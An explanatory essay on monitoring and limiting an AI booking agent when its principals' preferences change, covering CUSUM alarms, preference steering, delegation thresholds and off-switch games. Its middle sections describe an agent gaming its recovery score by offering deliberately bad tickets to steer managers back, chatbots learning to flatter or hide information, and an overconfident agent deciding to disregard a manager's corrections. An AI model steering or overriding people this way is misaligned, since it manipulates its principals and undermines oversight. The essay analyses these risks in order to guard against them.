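Even a competent agent makes mistakes, so someone has to decide how many are too many. At a competence of 0.95, two wrong bookings in a busy week are unremarkable. Changepoint detection distinguishes a lasting change from ordinary fluctuation, and its standard tool is Page's cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM. Gary Lorden, a mathematician at Caltech, worked out much of the theory of how quickly such tests can detect a change. According to *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), much of his early work on the problem came from collaborations with researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

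For the travel firm the test works as follows:

1. Choose two error rates, the normal one (0.05) and the one to detect (0.40).
2. After each checked booking, take the logarithm of how likely the outcome is at the higher rate divided by how likely it is at the normal rate. A wrong booking scores ln(0.40/0.05) = +2.08, and an acceptable one scores ln(0.60/0.95) = −0.46.
3. Add this to a running total. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
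4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h.

In symbols, with x for the outcome of booking t,

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln[p₁(x)/p₀(x)]),

where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of that outcome before and after the change.

The reset to zero prevents a long delay in detecting the change. While the agent is competent, each booking lowers the total by 0.33 on average. Without the reset, 1,000 such bookings would leave the total at around −333, and after the switch it would take about 600 bookings to get back to zero.

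*Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) sets the threshold at ln γ to keep the average time between false alarms at γ observations or more. For an average of at most one false alarm per 1,000 bookings, the threshold is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.91. The table shows how the total changes over a typical run of twelve bookings after the switch, five of them wrong.

| Booking | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
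|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | wrong | ok | ok | wrong | ok | ok | wrong | ok | ok | wrong | ok | wrong |
| Total | 2.08 | 1.62 | 1.16 | 3.24 | 2.78 | 2.32 | 4.40 | 3.94 | 3.48 | 5.56 | 5.10 | 7.18 |

The alarm comes at booking 12, which is close to the average. The average evidence per booking after the change is

D = 0.40 × 2.08 − 0.60 × 0.46 = 0.556 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easy the new pattern is to tell from the old one. The test needs ln γ nats before it raises an alarm and gains D per booking, so

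detection delay ≈ ln γ / D = 6.91 / 0.556 ≈ 12 bookings.

The approximation becomes exact as false alarms become rarer. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) also reports that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion, which means no other test with the same limit on false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay.

Because of the logarithm, cutting false alarms to one in 10,000 bookings adds only about four bookings to the delay. The delay depends more on how much evidence each booking provides.

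### Why someone has to check

The delay of 12 bookings assumes that someone judges every booking. If a reviewer checks one in five and the threshold stays the same, the agent makes about 62 bookings before the alarm. The firm loses 1.5 on each compared with asking, so it loses 93 in total instead of 19. It could reduce this loss by lowering the threshold, since 1,000 checks now cover 5,000 bookings. Allowing one false alarm per 1,000 bookings, or 200 checks, shortens the delay to about 48 bookings.

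Monitoring complaints alone detects the change more slowly. A rise in complaints from 1% to 8% of bookings provides only 0.099 nats of information per booking, so detection takes about 70 bookings, plus the weeks a complaint may take to arrive.

The reviewer should pick bookings at random rather than pick the ones the agent is least sure about, because bookings based on stale memories would not be among the ones it is least sure about.

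Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, study agents that repeatedly offer two options and learn which one wins. One of their algorithms also sets aside a fixed share of its decisions to check whether old results still hold, comparing every pair of options in turn. It keeps a window of recent results for each pair and restarts its learning from scratch if the win rates in the window's two halves differ by more than a threshold.

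Checking every pair of options this way can take many decisions. Ten options make 45 pairs, so an agent that uses a tenth of its decisions for checks and keeps 20 results per pair needs 9,000 decisions to fill every window. The travel firm's single running total needs far fewer, but it can't show which preference has changed.

Real detectors can also be much slower than the formula's minimum. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied the same theory to monitors that check a language model's output token by token (a token is a word or part of one) for the point where the model starts making things up. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of cases, with a delay of 11 to 13 tokens on those and 56 to 66 tokens when the misses were included. Itkin attributes most of the gap to the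 detector's score, which captured less than a quarter of the information in the data.

The firm's figure of 12 bookings is a best case for similar reasons. It depends on reviewers judging correctly, the firm knowing both error rates, and bookings being independent. Ten wrong tickets to the same conference are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

### How a long good record delays recognition

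Without a separate test, an agent might simply track the share of its bookings that people accept. If it treats preferences as fixed, it weighs every past booking equally. After n bookings at 0.95 and m more at 0.60, its estimate of its own competence is

(0.95n + 0.60m) / (n + m).

The estimate falls to 0.90, the break-even point, when m = n/6. After a record of 100 bookings, it takes about 17 more bookings to fall below 0.90. After 1,000, it takes about 167, and the firm loses 250 compared with asking. The agent with the longer record therefore keeps making the same mistake for ten times as long, and it probably has more authority too.

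One remedy is for the agent to give old evidence less weight, for example by reducing the weight of all its past evidence by 2% with each new booking. Its record then never counts for more than about 50 bookings, however long it has worked for the firm. Its estimate m bookings after the switch is 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.98ᵐ, which drops below 0.90 after 8 bookings.

That is faster than CUSUM's 12, but it causes more false alarms. Three wrong bookings in a row lower the agent's estimate from 0.95 to 0.894, whereas an agent that weighed 1,000 past bookings equally would need 56 in a row to fall below 0.90. With forgetting, chance alone gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 0.022, so 0.90 is only 2.3 standard deviations below the true value, and a competent agent's estimate will occasionally fall below it.

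Kolpaczki and colleagues call forgetting a passive way to adapt, and contrast it with actively testing for a change and discarding old data only when the test finds one. Their Beat the Winner Reset algorithm falls between the two. The current favourite option faces challengers in rounds, and a round ends when either side reaches a set number of wins. That number grows only logarithmically with the favourite's winning streak, and resets when the favourite loses a round. If the best option wins at least three-quarters of its comparisons, winning a round takes 11 wins at the start of a streak, 45 in the hundredth consecutive round and 63 in the thousandth. The favourite is therefore 40% harder to dislodge in the thousandth round than in the hundredth, whereas with a simple average it would be ten times as hard.

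The travel firm can let the agent learn from its full record and still detect a drop in performance quickly by running a separate CUSUM (cumulative sum) test. The CUSUM never falls below zero, so past successes can't build up and delay the alarm.

### Why gradual drift is harder to detect

A small change provides little evidence per booking, so detecting it takes longer. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) concludes from the delay formula that the average delay is large for faint changes and small otherwise. The table applies the formula to different error rates, assuming one false alarm per 1,000 bookings and that every booking is checked. The last column multiplies the delay by the loss per booking compared with asking.

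| Error rate after the change | Nats per booking | Delay in bookings | Loss per booking | Loss before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.021 | 334 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.070 | 98 | 0.25 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 0.140 | 49 | 0.50 | 25 |
| 0.40 | 0.556 | 12 | 1.50 | 19 |

A rise to 0.10 takes the longest to detect but does no harm by this measure, because it only brings the agent to the break-even point. Although each wrong decision costs the same, rises to 0.15 and 0.20 cost the firm more than the rise to 0.40 because they go unnoticed for much longer.

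These delays also assume that the firm has set the test for the right error rate, which it can't know in advance. If it sets the test for 0.40 and the true rate is 0.15, the average booking lowers the total, and only a chance cluster of errors will set off the alarm. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) covers cases where the pattern after the change is known only to lie within some range, and its solution is to set the test for the hardest case in that range. If the firm cares about any error rate of 0.15 or more, it should set the test for 0.15. The overnight switch to 0.40 would then take about 19 bookings to detect instead of 12, which is a modest extra delay to accept for not missing the slower changes.

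Suppose instead that the new policy spreads through five equally busy departments, one at a time. When only the first has switched, the error rate across the firm is 0.12, and a single test for the whole firm would need about 183 bookings to detect the change. A separate test for each department would need only 12 bookings from the department that switched, or about 62 across the firm. The overall rate of false alarms would be about the same, because each of the five tests covers a fifth of the bookings. But separate tests react more slowly when all the departments switch at once, because each test uses only its own department's bookings.

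A test that compares recent results with slightly older ones can also miss gradual drift. Suppose the agent's competence falls steadily from 0.95 to 0.60 over 700 bookings, and a monitor compares the two halves of the last 100. The halves differ by only 0.025 on average, while chance alone produces differences of about 0.04. The monitor could miss the whole decline because the results it uses as a baseline are getting worse too. CUSUM avoids this by keeping the original error rate of 0.05 as its reference. A firm that grants authority on recent results alone can miss gradual drift for the same reason.

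## Deciding whether to follow the new preferences

An alarm shows that people have begun to reject the agent's bookings, but not why, and only some of the possible reasons justify revising the agent's beliefs about the firm. Suppose the alarm goes off after a week when managers cancelled several direct flights and chose cheaper ones with a stopover. This could have at least five explanations.

The firm may have made a lasting change, as it did when it switched from speed to low cost. Such a change has no end date and comes from someone who is entitled to make it and still wants it after seeing the consequences, for example that the average trip will take three hours longer. In that case, the agent should adopt the new rule and keep a dated copy of the old one in case the firm switches back.

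The new preference may instead reflect a temporary need, such as a spending freeze until the end of the quarter. If the reason for the request will expire, the agent should follow the new preference until it does, then go back to the old one without being reminded.

A manager may also have made a mistake. Perhaps she typed a fare limit of €40 instead of €400, or she wants cheap tickets because she wrongly believes that finance has cut the travel budget. The agent can tell her that no flight to Madrid costs €40, or that the budget has not been cut, and ask whether she still wants the change. It should not store the new preference until she answers.

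Sometimes the instruction comes from someone without the authority to give it. A junior traveller can choose her own seat but can't set the firm's travel policy. Neither can a hotel chain, even if it claims in a confirmation email that company policy now requires premium rooms. The agent should check the sender against a list of people who set travel policy, kept where outsiders can't edit it. If the sender isn't on the list, the agent should keep its current rules and tell the travel manager. The Claude agent that gave away an office vending business's stock needed this check, because the customers had no right to set prices.

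Finally, the agent may have caused the change. If it lists the cheapest fares first, managers may come to prefer those fares because they see them first. The test is whether people who saw the fares in another order, or who booked without the agent, changed their minds too. If they didn't, a person should ask the manager to choose again before the agent learns anything from the choice.

Checking the sender first makes sense because it is quick and an unauthorised request needs no further tests. The agent's own influence is the hardest cause to rule out, because its log covers only people who used the agent.

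### Temporary needs and lasting changes

People often don't say how long a request should last, and they may not have thought about it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and values. They cite evidence that passing states such as hunger change what people want. A manager who has been up since 4 a.m. and asks for a business-class seat has a new short-term want, but she may still be as keen as ever to cut costs. An agent that concludes from her request that the firm now values comfort has mistaken a short-term want for a change in values.

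In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested whether agents notice that a request is temporary. They gave 16 language models 205 tasks in a simulated iPhone environment, each with requirements that the user didn't state but would expect the agent to meet. In one task, the user wants less on-screen motion while editing a video, and the calendar shows that the session ends in two hours. Agents turned on a phone-wide setting that reduces motion and made no plan to turn it off.

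Across 10 models, agents had no plan to undo a change in 64% of cases where the wording implied a limited period. In tasks that involved temporary changes, 7 models failed to restore the user's earlier settings 58% of the time. For example, agents switched off a background ocean sound to help someone read and never switched it back on. The 16 models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.2-pro, which did best overall but met every requirement in only 48.3% of tasks.

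These percentages probably overstate how often agents make this mistake in ordinary use. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it, and they drew the failure patterns from runs in which an agent met some requirements and missed others. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested. The behavior is a mistake only when the wording of the request hints at a limited period, because someone who simply asks for reduced motion may want it permanently.

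The agents in these tests couldn't ask the user anything, which removes the easiest remedy. Suppose the travel manager says to keep fares low, and the agent can't tell whether she means this month or from now on. If it guesses wrong, its competence on the affected bookings is 0.60 instead of 0.95, which costs the firm 1.75 per booking. Asking costs 0.5. If the answer affects only one booking, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong guess is above 0.5 / 1.75, or about 29%. If it affects ten, the threshold drops to about 3%. So an agent should be much more willing to ask how long a preference will last than to ask about a single ticket.

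### Whose preferences should count

Even when a change in preferences is lasting, informed and authorised, it may be unclear whether to follow it. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. Both instructions come from Alice, and she gave the first to cover requests like the second.

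Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), in which each condition θ of the person's mind has its own reward function, makes the problem precise. Its transition function,

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ),

gives the probability of the next state and the next θ together, so the agent's action aₜ can change which reward function is in force.

An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function, and the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) earns the most reward. In a DR-MDP, different policies may be best under different reward functions. If no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, Carroll and colleagues call the problem *normatively ambiguous*. Someone then has to decide which reward function to use to score each step, because the mathematics doesn't determine that choice.

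One of their examples concerns Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, the agent can show him some or do nothing. Showing them makes him a believer at the next step, while doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His reward depends on his state at the time:

| Bob's state | Agent does nothing | Agent shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

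Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment. The table groups them by whose preferences count and gives the agent's best policy under each over ten steps if Bob starts in his natural state.

| Whose preferences count | Notion | Rule | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial, or another fixed set | Initial reward | Score every step by Bob's first preferences | Do nothing |
| | Privileged reward | Score every step by one set that the designer picks | Depends on the set |
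| Current | Real-time reward | Score each step by Bob's preferences at that step | Show conspiracies |
| | Myopic reward | The same, but plan only one step ahead | Do nothing |
| | Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but let his preferences develop as they would without the agent | Do nothing |
| | Natural shifts reward | Score each step by the preferences he would have had without the agent | Do nothing |
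| Final | Final reward | Score every step by Bob's last preferences | Show conspiracies |
| All | ParetoUD | Accept only policies that every set of preferences rates at least as high as doing nothing | Do nothing |

If Bob's current preferences count at each step, doing nothing for ten steps earns 10 × 10 = 100. Showing conspiracies every time loses 100 on the first step, while Bob still objects, and earns 100 on each of the other nine, for a total of 800. So the agent turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Planning over only two steps would prevent this, since influence would earn 0 and doing nothing 20, but over three steps influence would earn 100 and doing nothing only 30.

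A myopic reward, which covers only the next step, protects Bob only if he doesn't already believe in conspiracies. If he does, the agent keeps feeding them to him. Such a reward also favours clickbait, which pleases readers at first but makes them less trusting later.

Judging actions by Bob's final preferences gives the agent even more freedom. Showing conspiracies scores 1,000 over ten steps because the converted Bob approves of all of it, including the step he hated at the time. Even over a single step, it scores 100, compared with 10 for the alternative. Carroll and colleagues say this resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. The chatbot may then learn to flatter them or hide information.

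Using Bob's initial preferences looks safe if he starts out as a non-believer, since showing him conspiracies would score −1,000. If he starts out as a believer, the agent keeps him one, and converts him again if he returns to his natural state by chance. Periodically collecting new feedback may not help, because Bob, once influenced, would ask for more conspiracies. Natural shifts reward has a related weakness, shown by another example in which Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. Under both initial preferences and natural shifts reward, the agent pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

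ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, lets every possible version of Bob veto a policy. Among the policies that no version vetoes, it picks one where no alternative would be better for one version without being worse for another. Each conspiracy the agent shows leaves the natural Bob 110 worse off than doing nothing would, so his veto stops the agent from ever showing one.

That is the right result for Bob, but the same numbers describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. Her AI trainer can nudge her to work out, which she dislikes when tired and wants once she has energy. Because any rule based only on the numbers has to treat Bob and Diana alike, every notion that leaves Bob alone also leaves Diana on the couch, and the two that convert Bob also nudge her to work out. Carroll and colleagues don't insist that nudging Diana is right, since it could be paternalistic,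 but many people would want a trainer to do it.

An all-preferences rule would be too cautious for the travel firm as well. Applied trip by trip, it would let the agent book the 60 trips in 100 where the quick option is also cheap enough, and the firm would have to book the other 40 itself. That could be sensible for a week while managers work out what the firm wants, but as a permanent policy it would stop the agent from booking trips that fit the firm's current preference because they conflict with one it has abandoned.

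### How a recovery score can reward steering

A firm can usually settle whose preferences count by referring to its current policy, as long as someone with the authority to set that policy did so. However, the agent can influence people's current preferences, which is a problem for any score based on how soon they accept the agent's choices again.

After the switch to low cost, the agent can recover either by learning to book cheap tickets or by getting the firm to want fast ones again. Suppose learning takes 60 bookings. To steer the firm back, the agent picks cheap tickets with a 5 a.m. departure and two stopovers, even when a better cheap one is available. After 15 bookings, the frustrated managers tell it to go back to direct flights. Its old rules are right again, its acceptance rate returns to 0.95, and its recovery time is 15 bookings instead of 60. Judging the agent by the firm's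 current preferences doesn't expose the trick, because the managers now really want direct flights.

This is an inference from Carroll and colleagues' model, not an experimental result. Their closest case is the agent that converts Bob again after he has changed his mind. The agent wouldn't need to plan this. Carroll and colleagues' definition of an incentive to influence people includes side effects, so it applies even if the highest-scoring behaviour just happens to change what people want. An agent trained to recover quickly could learn to offer awkward cheap tickets simply because it scored better in the runs where it offered them.

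The incentive may also outlast the recovery period. For a simplified DR-MDP with two reward functions and a one-way change between them, Carroll and colleagues prove that an agent maximising current reward does better by causing the change if this raises the long-run average reward and the agent plans far enough ahead. Suppose good cheap tickets sell out so quickly that the travel agent can never get more than 90% of them accepted. Returning to direct flights would then give it 0.05 more acceptances per booking indefinitely. If the agent initially lost two acceptances by steering the firm back, it would break even after 40 bookings.

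To prevent this, a score has to measure changes in the firm's preferences as well as the acceptance rate. The firm could judge every booking by its policy on the day of the switch, so that a return to direct flights would count against the agent. But this is the initial-reward rule again, and it would penalize the agent for following the firm's new preferences even if the firm had changed its mind a second time for good reasons.

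A comparison group works better. The firm could randomly assign 100 managers to the agent and another 100 to a human travel desk. If 30 managers in the agent's group and 8 in the other group want direct flights again after three months, the agent probably accounts for about 22 of the 30. The firm would consider the agent recovered only if its acceptance rate was back at the baseline and the difference between the groups was close to zero. If the difference was large, someone would have to read what the agent told managers before concluding that it had manipulated them, because it may have told them truthfully that cheap fares add four hours to a trip.

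### Preference change as something to govern

Kanwal and Tran think it is implausible to stop AI systems from influencing what people want, so they propose limiting that influence. They call this *constructive alignment*, after the view in psychology that people form preferences through interaction rather than merely revealing ones they already had. The system would pursue a person's well-being, but only with policies that satisfy five constraints. It should avoid setting the person's layers of preference against one another, and the person should be able to endorse the outcome in hindsight. It should not shift preferences too far or add to the factual errors behind them. When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

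The limit on shifting preferences, which they call *bounded influence*, resembles the comparison between the two groups of managers. It compares the person's expected preferences under the agent's policy π with those under a reference policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]),

where d is a measure of distance. The sum of Δ(t) over time must stay within a budget B, and no single Δ(t) may exceed a cap δ.

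For the travel firm, let θ be the weight that managers put on speed, from 0 to 1. Without the agent's influence, θ would stay at 0.2 for four months, but with it the monthly values are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The gaps are therefore 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and their total of 0.6 exceeds a budget of 0.5 even though no single gap exceeds a cap of 0.3.

Kanwal and Tran's cap limits the size of the gap at any moment, although they present it as a limit on the rate of change. A sudden jump from 0 to 0.3 would pass just as a gradual rise would. To limit the rate, the cap would have to restrict how much the gap grows from one step to the next. The formula also compares averages, so it would show no influence if the agent pushed half the managers towards speed and the other half away from it by the same amount.

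Choosing the reference policy is harder. For the travel firm, even a plain list of fares isn't neutral, because sorting it by price favours cheap tickets and sorting it by duration favours fast ones. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for an educational system may be a human tutor, and they acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline fails when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. In those cases, less influence isn't necessarily better, and someone has to judge which changes are improvements. Their framework doesn't settle that judgement or the size of the budget and the cap, but it does require designers to state their choices. They also argue that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so an agent that books a few flights would face much lighter requirements than a chatbot that someone confides in every day.

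## Deciding how far to reduce the agent's authority

Once the firm has decided to follow the new preference, the agent's objectives are partly wrong, but it can still buy tickets without approval. The simplest response is to make the agent ask before every action. This is right for ordinary ticket purchases, but it wastes managers' time on harmless actions and can do damage if a task is half finished or nobody is available to answer.

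### A threshold for acting alone

The firm's original calculation assumed that a person always answers correctly. Managers make mistakes too, so let q be the probability that the person's choice is acceptable. Let L be the cost of a wrong booking and c the cost of asking, with an acceptable booking still worth 1. For an agent with competence p,

acting alone is worth p − (1 − p)L, and

asking is worth q − (1 − q)L − c.

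The agent should therefore act alone only if

p ≥ q − c/(1 + L).

The firm gains 1 + L whenever an acceptable booking replaces a wrong one, so asking the person is worthwhile only if the person's accuracy exceeds the agent's by more than c/(1 + L).

With L = 4, c = 0.5 and a person who is always right, the threshold is 0.90, as before. If L, the loss from a mistake, is 40 instead, the threshold rises to 0.988. If L stays at 4 but the person is right only 90% of the time, the threshold drops to 0.80.

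The last threshold is lower because asking has become worse, not because the agent has improved. At q = 0.9, asking is worth 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0, so the firm would do just as well to leave the trip unbooked. The formula only compares acting with asking, so the firm should also check that the better of the two beats doing nothing.

The threshold also depends on how many bookings one answer settles. If 30 employees are going to the same conference and the agent can ask once for all of them, asking costs 0.5/30 per booking and the threshold rises to 0.997. Even an agent at its baseline of 0.95 should ask in that case.

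### Different limits for different actions

The table applies the formula to four actions the travel agent might take, assuming that the person is always right and the asking cost is 0.5. The last column shows the probability of a change in preferences above which asking is the better choice, assuming competence is 0.95 if preferences haven't changed and 0.60 if they have.

| Action | Cost of a mistake | Competence needed | At 0.95 | At 0.60 | Chance of a change that justifies asking |
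|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a fare for a day | 0.2 | 0.58 | Acts alone | Acts alone | None is high enough |
| Book a room with free cancellation | 1 | 0.75 | Acts alone | Asks | 57% |
| Buy an ordinary ticket | 4 | 0.90 | Acts alone | Asks | 14% |
| Buy a non-refundable package for a client event | 40 | 0.988 | Asks | Asks | Asks already |

The last column matters because an alarm may be false. If the firm puts the chance of a real change at 30%, the agent's expected competence is 0.95 − 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.845. The agent should then start asking about tickets but keep booking cancellable rooms without asking. A firm that could only choose between full autonomy and none would get one of these decisions wrong.

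*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026), a conceptual proposal without experiments, calls the set of actions an agent may take without asking its *delegation envelope*. An action belongs to the envelope if the agent is confident enough that it has understood the request, used permitted evidence and followed the procedure, and that it has the authority to act. More severe actions never require less confidence. The threshold formula is one way to set the required confidence.

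The running example is also about travel. The agent may rebook a domestic trip without approval if the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. Within those limits it may hold a fare, but it needs approval to buy an international ticket.

Armesto and Kolb show that tightening every condition can only shrink the envelope. They treat splitting an action into safer parts as a different kind of revision, which is often more useful for contraction. If "book a flight" is a single permission, the firm must either keep it or withdraw it. If the firm splits it into holding a fare and paying for it, the agent can keep permission to hold fares but lose permission to pay. Armesto and Kolb also point out that individually permitted steps can add up to something nobody permitted. A limit of 200 per trip wouldn't stop a stale agent from overspending by 190 on each of 100 trips, so a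 contraction should probably cap the total as well.

The firm can also reduce the agent's authority for only some types of trip. A competence of 0.60 is an average across all trips. Suppose the fastest ticket is also the cheapest on 63 trips in 100, and the agent gets 95% of those right and none of the others. If it acts alone on the 63 and asks about the other 37, the average booking is worth 0.66, compared with 0.50 if it asks every time. The agent can tell the two types apart just by checking whether the fastest ticket is also the cheapest.

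### The off-switch game

So far the firm has imposed the limits, but an agent might also have its own reasons to defer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an agent would defer.

In their game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot wants whatever is best for the human and has three options. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or switches the robot off. A rational human allows the action exactly when U is positive, so

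waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], while

the better of acting and stopping is worth max(E[U], 0).

Waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the robot than acting immediately or switching itself off, because the human stops harmful actions and allows the rest. This holds even if the robot is fairly sure that the action is good, but it requires the human's choice to provide information about the action's value. If lightning switched the robot off with a probability unrelated to that value, waiting would sometimes lead to acting and sometimes to stopping, and on average could never be better than the better of those two options.

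The gain can be tiny, however. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

E[max(U, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution and density functions. With a mean of 1 and a deviation of 0.5, waiting is worth 1.004 and acting is worth 1, so deference gains 0.004. With a mean of 0.5 and a deviation of 2, waiting is worth 1.07 and acting 0.5, a gain of 0.57.

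If each question cost 0.5, as it does at the travel firm, only the second robot would ask. The original game does not include this cost. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) reports that later work by Freedman and Gleave showed that the original game's main results require human feedback to be free.

The game also gives the human only a veto. A manager who can only reject a ticket prevents the loss of 4 but doesn't produce an acceptable booking. With a veto alone, the travel agent should act if (1 − p) × 4 ≤ 0.5, so the threshold is 0.875 instead of 0.90. At a competence of 0.60, a veto leaves the firm with 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 per trip, compared with 0.50 if the manager can name a better ticket. An approval request should therefore invite a correction, because a yes/no button loses most of the benefit.

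### An agent that is sure of itself does not defer

In the off-switch game, the robot gains less from waiting for the human to decide as it becomes more certain of U, the value of its action to the human. If it is completely certain, waiting is optimal only if the human never makes a mistake, and even then it gains nothing. This is a serious problem after a regime change, because the robot's incentive to wait depends on beliefs about the human that may be out of date.

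An agent that assumes preferences are fixed becomes more confident in its competence with every approved booking. After 100 bookings, it estimates its competence at 0.95, with a standard deviation of about 0.022. After 1,000, the standard deviation is 0.007, so a competence below 0.90 seems almost impossible to the agent. When the preference switches to low cost, the agent still sees no reason to ask and will not reduce its own autonomy, which follows logically from its assumption that preferences are fixed.

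Garber and colleagues credit Carey (2018) with relaxing the game's assumption that the human and the machine have exactly the same payoffs. An agent with outdated objectives violates that assumption without ill intent, because it still pursues what the firm used to want.

Corrections can even make matters worse. Suppose the agent is certain that the firm wants direct flights, and so treats any rejection as the manager's mistake. It starts out 90% sure that she is reliable and errs 2% of the time, and allows a 10% chance that she is erratic and errs 40% of the time. She then rejects four bookings out of ten. That record is over 8,000 times as likely if she is erratic than if she is reliable, so the agent becomes 99.9% sure that she is erratic. Its estimate of q falls from 0.94 to 0.60, which lowers the threshold for acting alone from 0.84 to 0.50. The agent now has grounds to disregard her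 just when it should be listening. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude more generally that a robot that knows exactly what the human wants, and doubts her judgement, should try to prevent her mistakes.

The remedy is for the agent to allow for change. Say it assumes that each booking carries a 1 in 200 chance that the firm has switched, and that it gets no feedback. After n bookings its expected competence is

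0.95 − 0.35 × (1 − 0.995ⁿ),

which falls below 0.90 at the 31st booking. At that point it should ask, even though nothing has visibly gone wrong. If it assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance, it can go on for about 155 bookings.

Setting the assumed rate of change very high as a precaution could make the agent less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated robots with too much and too little uncertainty and found that a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. A travel agent chooses from hundreds of fares, so the loss from overstating its uncertainty could be large.

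### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. To study less extreme cases, they model a human who allows the action with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

A larger β means more mistakes, which are most common when little is at stake. For normal beliefs, they show that the gain from waiting is

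Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C),

where π′ measures how strongly the human's choice responds to U, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if her interventions were random.

With β = 0.5, a human wrongly blocks an action worth 1 about 12% of the time. If the robot's estimate of an action's value has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, human error turns a gain of 0.004 from waiting for the human into a loss of about 0.10. If the estimate has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 2, the gain only falls from 0.57 to about 0.51. Human error is therefore a good reason for a robot to act alone only when the robot is well informed about the action's value.

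Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the normal beliefs and the particular error curve. They need only the probability that the human chooses correctly when the action is good, r₊, and when it is bad, r₋. In the travel example, waiting for a veto is then worth

p × r₊ × 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − r₋) × 4,

before any cost of asking. If the manager is right 90% of the time either way, free questions are worth asking up to a competence of 0.973. Above that, her mistakes do more harm than they prevent. At 0.60, waiting is worth 0.38 and acting alone −1.0, so even a fairly careless manager is a large improvement on a stale agent.

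The two probabilities matter separately. A manager who is tired of requests may approve everything, which makes r₊ equal to 1 and r₋ equal to 0. Waiting then gives the same result as acting alone, except that the firm also loses 0.5 per question. The firm has formally reduced the agent's authority, but each booking is now worth −1.5. This is another reason to let the agent keep making low-stakes choices, since managers are more likely to read requests when there are fewer of them.

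### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Garber and colleagues extend the off-switch game to cases in which the human and the agent each lack some information. For example, a manager might know what the firm now wants while only the agent knows today's fares.

In one of the paper's examples, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows which version the code it has obtained was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the payoff from running the code; not running it is worth 0.

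| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the human can't tell whether the code is legacy or modern. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it is 2, so the pair earns 1 on average. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code, which raises their average to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking the human, even though she is perfectly rational and they share the same interests.

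An assistant can always defer without loss to a human who knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything she does. In between, Garber and colleagues find cases where giving the human more information, or the assistant less, makes the best assistant defer less often. Adding a limited channel of communication between them can have the same effect. So a firm can't assume that giving managers more information will always make an agent more willing to defer.

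The agent can avoid the problem by passing on all the relevant information it has, because the person can then decide alone. An approval request should therefore show the alternatives with their prices and times. A manager who sees only "Approve this ticket?" is in the same position as the human who doesn't know which code she is running. Disclosing everything is easy for a few fares but hard for, say, a thousand-line change to a program.

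The result is a weak argument for preserving an agent's authority when its objectives are out of date. The assistant in the example knows all the payoffs correctly, the game has one step, and feedback carries no penalty. Bypassing the human is optimal only if the assistant's payoffs are correct, and an agent that has missed a change of preferences has the wrong ones.

### Levels between acting alone and asking first

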